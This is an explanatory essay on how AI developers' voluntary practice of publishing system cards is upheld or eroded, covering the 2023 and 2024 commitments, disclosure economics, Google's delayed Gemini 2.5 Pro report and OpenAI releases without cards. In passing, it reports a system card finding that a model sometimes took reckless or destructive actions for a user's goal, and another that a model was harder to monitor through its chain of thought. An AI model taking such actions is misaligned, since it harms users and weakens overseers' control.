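# How informal industry norms on AI model release are enforced or eroded

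## What a system card is, who promised to publish one, and what could keep the promise

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model it has put into use, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some firms call it a model card. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, normally publish one on the day of release, and customers, researchers and journalists have come to expect it.

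For most of the practice's history, no law required developers to publish system cards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires the developers it covers to publish such reports. Before that, publication depended on habit, public promises, and how far other people were willing to penalize a firm that didn't publish. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released at least one prominent model without publishing a safety report the same day, which provides some evidence of how severe those penalties are.

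### From a two-page record to a 319-page report

The practice of publishing system cards began with a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach one, with a length of one to two pages. (The paper appeared online in October 2018 and at a conference in January 2019, and most people give it the later date.) The researchers argued that users had little way of learning how a model would fail until it did. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Documentation for trained models, where any existed, gave little warning of such failures.

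The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative analyses are distinctive because the developer breaks test results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. Mitchell and colleagues drew on the data sheets that come with electronic components and on warning labels for food and toys. They did not ask firms to give up trade secrets. They also expected firms to have a commercial reason to supply the details, since users would be better informed and could compare models once cards became standard.

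The short form became popular and is still in use. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 study, covered 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, and Mitchell was among the researchers who welcomed it in print.

Frontier developers' reports grew much longer, presumably because a general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses. By 2025, developers were also using the card to report results under their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI (2025) introduced its card for the o3 and o4-mini models as the first under version 2 of its framework, and noted that an internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed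 the results.

A recent example is Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. The card opens with an executive summary, then covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, child safety, and resistance to hijacking when the model works as an agent. The longest part, at about 119 pages, is the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. Ordinary capability scores take up less than half as much space.

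Some of this material would be out of place in an advertisement. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

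Cards also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists full cards, addenda and updates side by side. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in earlier cards and refers readers back to them. But the *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update, much like a full card, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), hallucinations and alignment. Anyone counting the models that have a system card must decide whether to include those covered only by an addendum or update.

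### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Two sets of voluntary commitments, meaning public promises with no penalty of their own, turned part of this habit into something a critic could quote. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth, they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For dangerous capabilities the companies kept a reservation: they would publish evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Eight more firms signed in September 2023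 and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including all seven companies that had made the White House commitments in July 2023, as well as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two passages on reporting. The signatories affirmed a list of existing best practices, one of which was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. In clause VII they also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds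 and safeguards.

The UK government published the web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and an update on 7 February 2025 added more organisations that had joined the commitments.

Under an exception in Clause VII, a signatory may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. The clause leaves open who should receive what, a question Belfield (2025) takes up in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. An outsider who reads a thin public report can't tell whether the signatory broke its promise or shared the rest privately with a government.

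The commitments also differ in which models they cover. The July 2023 text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not require a company to publish a report on a new model that merely equalled a rival's best. Wang and colleagues record that the White House changed this wording in September 2023 to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. That would include a new flagship from a company behind the frontier, but it would still leave out a cheaper or smaller model that millions of people might use. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI more broadly, to include general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

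Neither set of commitments sets a publication deadline. The White House preamble lists publishing test results as part of a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, which suggests publication by the day of release, but the sixth commitment itself gives no date. The expectation of a same-day report seems to come from what developers do. For instance, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to share its test findings "in the model's system card at launch", and the card is dated 3 September 2026, the day of the release.

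No one became responsible for checking compliance, either. PBS reported in July 2023 that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues made the same criticism and added that much of the wording was too vague to determine whether a company had complied. To score the companies, they had to break the reporting commitment into seven yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reports limitations and safety evaluations.

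### Breaking a norm, a promise or a law

A developer that publishes a system card three weeks after releasing the model has departed from an informal norm, a practice that firms follow because other firms follow it and expect them to. It has arguably kept its White House promise, since it did publish. It may also have broken a law, depending on where it operates and when it released the model. If a developer breaks just a norm, critics can only appeal to what other firms do. If it breaks a voluntary commitment, they can also cite its own words. If it breaks a law, an official can investigate and impose a penalty.

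Defection, in the sense of departing from a norm that others still follow, can take several forms:

- Omission: the developer releases the model and publishes no safety report.
- Delay: the report appears after the public already has access. The number of days between the two is the publication lag.
- Thinning: a report appears on time, but with the important tests missing or described in a line or two.
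- Narrowed scope: the developer argues that this release is not of the kind that calls for a report, because the model is experimental, or not at the frontier, or only an update.

Anyone can spot the first two by checking dates. Thinning takes expertise to detect, and it may be common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation at all, often superficially. Most of these were not frontier models, so the figures don't apply directly to OpenAI or Google, but they do show which parts developers leave out when nobody insists on them. A longer report is not necessarily better, either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of presenting test results, warns that developers may pass off complete documentation as evidence of good testing,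 even though completeness doesn't show how rigorous the tests were.

Erosion is hardest to call a breach when a developer narrows the norm's scope, because the developer is claiming that the norm doesn't apply. The loose definitions of 2023 and 2024 make that claim easy to defend.

### Why silence might punish itself

No penalty backs the promise, but economists have a well-known argument that firms should publish anyway. It goes back to Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

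Suppose that each firm knows how good its product is, buyers know that it knows, publishing is free, and published reports are truthful. If every firm is silent, buyers can do no better than treat each product as average. This undervalues the best firms, so they publish. Buyers then lower their estimate of the firms that are still silent, which undervalues the better firms among them, so those firms publish too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. At the end of it, buyers correctly assume the worst of any silent firm.

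The argument changes a good deal once publishing costs something and some buyers don't notice whether firms publish. In an example with invented numbers, safety quality, *q*, is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across firms. Buyers pay a firm a price equal to the quality they believe it has. Publishing a report costs *c*. Only a share *s* of buyers notices whether a firm has published a report, and the rest pay the same either way.

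Say that all firms below some cut-off *t* stay silent. Their average quality is *t*/2, so attentive buyers pay a silent firm *t*/2 and a reporting firm its true *q*. Reporting therefore raises a firm's income by *s*(*q* − *t*/2), and the firm reports if this is more than *c*. A firm exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, which gives

*s*(*t* − *t*/2) = *c*, and so *t* = 2*c*/*s*.

Take *c* = 20 and let every buyer notice. Starting from general silence, buyers value every firm at 50, so firms above 70 gain by reporting. The silent firms now average 35, so those above 55 join in. The next cut-off is 47.5, and the process settles at 40. If fewer buyers notice, it settles much higher:

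| Share of buyers who notice reports | Firms stay silent below | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 40% or less | 100 (nobody reports) | 50 |

When buyers are inattentive, firms gain less from reporting. Decent firms then stay silent too, which makes silence look less bad even to the buyers who are paying attention. At 50% inattention, four-fifths of all firms stay silent, and a buyer who drew a harsh conclusion about any one of them would usually be wrong.

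For AI developers, *c* includes the staff time needed to write a card, and could also include running the tests, giving useful details to competitors, putting admissions in writing, and delaying a launch while a rival gets ahead. The Seoul exception for commercial information is in effect an acknowledgement that some of these burdens are real.

The value of *s* is harder to guess. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that model cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model, so developers do seem to gain something from documentation on Hugging Face. Only a small group of specialists visibly reads the system cards of frontier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls a reading of the system card "the traditional first post on a new frontier model", and skips whatever has not changed since the last few cards.

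Such readers can have influence out of proportion to their number. The day after Anthropic's June 2026 card appeared, the software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage another reader had found, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build frontier language models. One day later Anthropic revised the card and changed the safeguard to send such requests to a different model. The changelog gives no reason, but the timing suggests that the attention contributed to the change. A developer could also conclude from this episode that candour in a card brings trouble that silence would have avoided. In the terms of the example, attentive readers raise both *s* and *c*.

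Buyers also have to act on what they notice, because a customer who reads the report and still buys on price has the same effect on the firm as one who never opened it. They may have little reason to act, since much of what a frontier system card covers, such as help with weapons or large-scale hacking, would hurt people who never bought the product.

Detection software for child sexual abuse material is a useful test because its buyers are online platforms with professional safety teams, who should notice missing evidence. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified images. Researchers had called for evidence that these worked, but the makers were "reluctant to be the first mover". Unravelling therefore did not start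 until OpenAI published a card with evaluation details in November 2026. With so few suppliers, a platform that distrusted one for publishing no evidence may have had no alternative.

The original argument also applies to incomplete reports. A sceptical buyer should treat a missing section like a missing report. If a developer reports its coding scores but leaves out its biological weapons tests, the best guess is that those results were less flattering or that it ran no tests. Delay is safer for the firm, because while a report is "coming soon", buyers can't tell a good developer that is merely slow from a bad one that is hiding something. By the time the wait becomes suspicious, many customers will already have adopted the model.

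### Whether people treat missing information as bad news

This all depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that in the laboratory with a simple two-player game. The sender has private information and can reveal or withhold it. The receiver must then act on what the sender has or has not revealed. If the theory of unravelling were right, receivers would assume the worst when they heard nothing, and senders would have little reason to withhold information.

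Senders in fact disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. The experimenters also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. This last result is the most worrying for voluntary reporting, because it suggests that people who withhold bad news have judged their audience correctly and are not making a mistake that experience will correct.

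In the worked example, if every buyer notices whether a firm has reported but treats a silent firm as an average one, worth 50, a firm facing a reporting cost of 20 reports only if its quality is above 70. With fully sceptical buyers, the cut-off was 40. The silent firms' true average quality is 35, but they sell as if it were 50.

Jin and colleagues found this credulity "in the absence of repeated feedback", so people may learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what it concealed. AI customers seldom get that feedback, because they never learn what was in test results that a developer doesn't publish. Even a late report is of limited help, because the developer still chose what to put in it. The experiment is evidence about how people reason by default, and some large buyers may do better. A bank or hospital choosing a model has more at stake than a player in a laboratory game,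 and can ask the developer for the missing report. In an article on the economics site VoxEU, the researchers concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### What else could hold the practice up

If customers are an unreliable source of pressure, the practice needs other support, which may come from the same developers repeatedly releasing new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared twelve weeks after the card for Fable 5. A developer that skips a report in June will soon face the same customers, outside testers and officials again, and they can remember the omission. But someone has to be willing to act on it, and a customer who boycotts the best model on the market has to use worse software. The easiest way for rivals to retaliate is to cut back their own reports, which punishes nobody and gives the public less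 information.

Peer esteem may matter more in AI than in an ordinary industry, because developers compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care about safety and talk to each other across companies. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tended to score higher on the White House commitments. Peer pressure could explain this, but all six members were among the first seven companies to sign, so they may have been keener from the start.

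A gatekeeper is a body that controls something firms need, such as a journal, an insurer, a cloud host or an app store, and can make reporting a condition of access. One gatekeeper that checks for reports can make up for many buyers who don't. If an app store refused to list any model without a safety report, developers would need to publish one to be listed, even if the store's customers had never heard of system cards. Hugging Face offers developers a tool for writing model cards and a guidebook on how to structure them. These help by making reporting easier, but developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

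Finally, firms may report voluntarily because they expect a law if they don't. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A firm gains more from such a promise while a law looks likely. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, but the companies had less reason to fear federal consequences for breaking them.

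## Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". By that description, the model fell within even the narrow wording of the July 2023 White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google published its first safety report on the model 22 days after the release.

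### From release to full report

By 2 April, Fortune reporters were asking where the report was. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether Google had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the government bodies that test frontier models. Google had still not published a report a week later, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) made the omission public.

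Google then published its account of the model in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | First model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Expanded card with results on dangerous capabilities | 34 |
| 9 May | Updated card, adding a newer version of the model | 45 |
| 17 June | Technical report on the whole model family | 84 |

Google published the first model card 22 days after releasing the model, but the card contained little about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had a cover and seven numbered pages (Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight). Its safety results were five automated scores, given as changes from an older model, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in violations of Google's content policies. The main safety limitations Google listed were that the model refused too many requests and could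 sound "preachy". Google listed tests under its safety framework among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". It did not mention any outside testers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for 34 days before Google published its findings on whether the model could help with a serious attack. About half of the expanded 17-page model card dealt with dangerous capabilities. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. In the card as updated on 9 May, Google reported that the model had reached none of the critical levels. But it had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and had solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges pitched at an experienced professional.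 Google thought that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it was speeding up its safeguards.

The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, added an account of testing by outside groups. Google paid them, let them choose their own methods, and gave them several weeks with a version of the model labelled 6 May. One group had experts in biology, chemistry and logistics act as attackers, and found the model's instructions too general to make an attack possible. Another found the model markedly better at hacking than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The version they tested came six weeks after the public release in March, so their findings can't have informed the decision to release the model. The groups did not test the final version.

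### Which of the Seoul promises Google broke

Google's clearest breach was of Clause VIII. Signatories promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models, according to the text kept by AGORA. A company that uses no outside testers can comply by saying so. Google did not mention outside testers in its first model card, referred to unnamed "third party external testers" in the second, and did not answer direct questions about governments. The activist group PauseAI calls this an explicit violation in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

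That verdict seems right for the spring of 2025 but too strong for the period after June. The clause calls for an explanation of how outsiders are involved but doesn't require their names, and the technical report does explain how the outside groups worked. The report is still vague about governments. Google wrote that it engages "a government body" for models with new capabilities, but it didn't name the body or confirm that the body had tested this model.

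Google arguably broke its promises to report capabilities publicly and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments set a deadline, so on a literal reading Google complied with both by eventually publishing. But a promise to warn people about a product is much less useful if the warning can come after they have started using it. Google didn't cite the exceptions in Clause VII in its statements to the press, and the results were presumably not too sensitive to release, since it later published them.

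Compliance with Clause I is harder to judge. The clause requires signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI says that Google broke the spirit of this clause by publishing late and leaving out external testing. But the clause requires assessment, and a company can finish its tests before deployment and write them up later. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, argues in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the missing results suggested the testing was incomplete at release and perhaps still incomplete in mid-April.

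The cards offer some support for that suspicion. In April, Google wrote that its evaluations and adversarial tests "were held prior to release"; the 9 May version omits "prior to release". This may have been an ordinary edit, since the card now covered two versions of the model. Stronger support comes from Google's explanation in the later card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may therefore have relied partly on the older model's results when it released the new one. Its framework allows this, because the alert thresholds are meant to leave enough room for progress between rounds of testing. Whether this counts as assessing the new model depends on how much one trusts that margin. Google has not published the dates of the tests, so a breach of clause I remains unproven.

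### Whether a preview label can postpone the report

On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's later summary of the interview, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests. Doshi also said that an experimental release was meant to put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the model card would come with the production version. Google also distinguished short model cards from detailed technical reports, which it planned to publish once per model family, after the models became generally available. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

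A reasonable argument supports this policy. Google replaced the March version of the model in May and again in June, so a long report on the first version would soon have been out of date. Requiring a report on release day could also push safety staff to rush their tests or spend time on documents instead of safeguards. If Google had given the model to a few hundred testers under contract, few people would have expected a public report.

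But within days Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, saying that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The dangers that a safety report covers come from people having access, and someone who wants help breaking into a company's network gets the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one.

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same model that people had already been using for three weeks. Google was calling the model a "preview" by 16 April, but the benchmark scores in the card came from the experimental version of 25 March. In the May card, Google added a footnote explaining that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". If the tests were complete before release, as Google said, it could have published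 at least the main results with the model, marked as provisional.

If only finished products need a model card, a company can also avoid writing one by never taking a model out of preview. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its index of these documents, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google's policy of one full report per model family has a similar weakness. Bankston pointed out that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it was built on, and under the policy that version might never get its own results.

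These points support publishing short, provisional reports for early releases, but they don't justify publishing no report while the public uses the model.

### The letter from 60 parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind with the signatures of 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. The letter called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, it made three requests of Google:

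- to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible;
- to publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for all future releases;
- to name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, and say exactly when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It had declined to give this answer in April. It also told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google acknowledged that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing the model on 25 March.

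The disclosure was embarrassing because government testers who first see a model after its release can't advise against releasing it. But it did not by itself show that Google had broken a promise. In the Seoul text, a company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. The text also lets each company decide when sharing details with a government is appropriate.

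The letter got a journalist's question answered after nearly five months, but it carried no threat. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their commitments too, and that the group chose Google because it was nearby. Google's London office and reputation for caution made it easier to shame than a company with neither.

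### Google's reports since then

Google has since published its model cards much more promptly. The table gives the dates in Google's model card index, which shows only when Google published or last updated each card.

| Model | Public release | Date in Google's index | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Card and separate safety framework report |
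| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Seven-page card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Before 28 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Card |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected users only | Not listed by 23 November | None listed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not listed by 23 November | None listed |

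Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper Gemini models. The model cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash came out exactly 106 days apart. This matches the release period given in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), which suggests that Google published each card with its model.

Gemini 3 Pro is the best comparison with 2.5 Pro, since both were flagships. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month as the model, at most 12 days after its release. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* calls the model evaluated in that report "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". Google had kept the preview label but no longer used it as a reason to delay the report, which in practice met the parliamentarians' first request. Their letter may have helped, but California enacted SB 53 a month after it, and Google would have had to prepare for that law anyway.

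Google made less progress on naming its testers. According to a complaint on Zvi's blog, the Gemini 3 documents still didn't name the outside testing organisations, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account.

The reports also became less detailed again after Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card in nine places, including for the model's known limitations and how Google evaluated its safety. For dangerous capabilities, Google relied on its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, arguing that 3.5 Flash was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas. It ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and reported that the new model was below the critical level, but gave no scores. Google's argument may well be correct, but readers can't verify it from the card.

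Google does not seem to have followed up with a separate safety framework report on Gemini 3.5. On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page had a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. A month later, in a card for its audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) named Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash as the models it had evaluated for frontier safety. Google had therefore run a new evaluation, but on a model later than Gemini 3.5. Part of the explanation is that there was no larger Gemini 3.5 to report on. In early September, Shao described Google's next flagship as "nowhere to be seen".

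That autumn, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google opened one flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users on 28 October and released another, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. On 23 November the index had no card for either. Carbon's missing card is easier to defend because access was restricted, though Google had applied that reasoning too broadly in 2025. Neon had been out for only five days, and Google may have published its card elsewhere or added it later. But Gemini 3 Pro, released exactly a year before Neon, has a card in the index dated the day of its release.

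## OpenAI decides which releases need a system card

OpenAI has more often argued that a release needs no safety report of its own, whereas Google accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed one and argued only about the timing. The promises of 2023 and 2024 cover frontier models but let each company judge whether a product is at the frontier and whether it counts as a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it judged the model to be behind the frontier. For its most expensive versions, labelled Pro, it has relied on cards written for cheaper versions, apparently because it does not regard the Pro versions as separate models.

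### Deep Research

OpenAI's first lapse of 2025 was a late system card. In February it released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds, but it published the card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn noted in April. Also in February, OpenAI published a card for GPT-4.5, although the *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes that release as only a "research preview". OpenAI was therefore not following the rule Google argued for with Gemini in April, that early releases can go without a card.

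The delay did OpenAI very little harm. Nolan and Kahn mentioned it in one sentence of an article about Google. Kevin Bankston, quoted in the same article, called such failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. When the article appeared, the card had been out for more than a month, so critics had nothing left to demand.

### "Not a frontier model"

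On 14 April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a system card. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

The defence has some basis in what OpenAI promised. Even the looser White House wording of September 2023 covered only a company's new best model, and OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, mainly in programming. In the month it released GPT-4.1, it also published a full card for o3, a stronger model. The broader Seoul definition is less clear-cut, but OpenAI could reasonably say that GPT-4.1 didn't meet it either.

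But OpenAI usually did more than it had promised. TechCrunch wrote that a system card "typically accompanies" the company's releases. Mitchell and colleagues had also intended their original model card for weaker models.

OpenAI has to test a model to know that it is behind the frontier, and the results of those tests would make up much of a system card. A two-page document showing that GPT-4.1 scored below o3 on the dangerous-capability tests would have let outsiders check OpenAI's claim that the model was behind the frontier.

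A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to all users. TechCrunch (2025) noted at the time that AI researchers had accused the company of lowering its standards. GPT-4.1 was a large improvement for many of its users. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

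As that headline suggests, the missing card doesn't seem to have put many customers off. One customer, the software developer Manton Reece (2025), wrote that the omission was "a little concerning" but that he didn't want to overreact. Reece enjoys reading system cards, and if even he reacted this mildly, OpenAI had little reason to worry about its other customers.

OpenAI made one concession in May 2025, when it opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page with its models' scores on harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. The hub let critics compare some figures across models. It didn't include tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are the main reason to want a system card for a powerful model.

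### The Pro versions

The dispute over Pro versions concerns the most capable products OpenAI sells. Pro costs much more than the standard version and takes longer to answer. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI described the Pro version as the GPT-5 thinking model with a setting for "parallel test time compute", and listed it as the successor to o3-pro. Test time is when a model is answering a question rather than being trained. Both versions apparently have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

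OpenAI hasn't described the mechanism in detail, but outsiders believe that the system makes several attempts at a question at once and then selects the best. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 20% and *n* = 8, this comes to 83%. The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways and the system has to pick out the right answer. But without further training, the system can usually get the right answer to some questions that the model alone usually gets wrong.

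OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a card for Thinking only. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work ("SOTA" means state of the art). They compared its published scores with those of its two main rivals:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
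|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| HLE, no tools | Expert-level questions | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| HLE, with tools | The same, with aids such as web search | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro leads in four of the table's five rows, though its lead on GPQA Diamond is too small to matter, and the companies used different tools for the HLE and BrowseComp tests. None of these benchmarks measures danger directly. Mahajan and the co-author inferred that a model this good at academic reasoning would also lead on tests of virology and other sensitive biology, which is plausible, but the table doesn't show it. The table also doesn't compare Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so readers can't tell from it how much the Thinking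 card understated Pro's capabilities.

They ran LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, by mistake. They had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the run cost $6,000 in computing. The scores were well above what they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. When they looked for official results for comparison, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, had no system card either. They estimate that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 appeared, the best available model for biology with potentially harmful uses had no published safety tests.

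### Whether a safe model makes a safe system

One of their readers set out what is probably OpenAI's reasoning. Anyone who can use the ordinary model can also build scaffolding, which is software that runs the model repeatedly and manages the results. An attacker could query GPT-5.4 Thinking many times and have another model choose the best answer. OpenAI's safety checks on the ordinary model therefore have to allow for malicious scaffolding. If the model passes, OpenAI's own scaffolding shouldn't make it unsafe. OpenAI gave a version of this explanation for o3-pro in 2025, when it referred customers to the o3 card because the two shared an underlying model.

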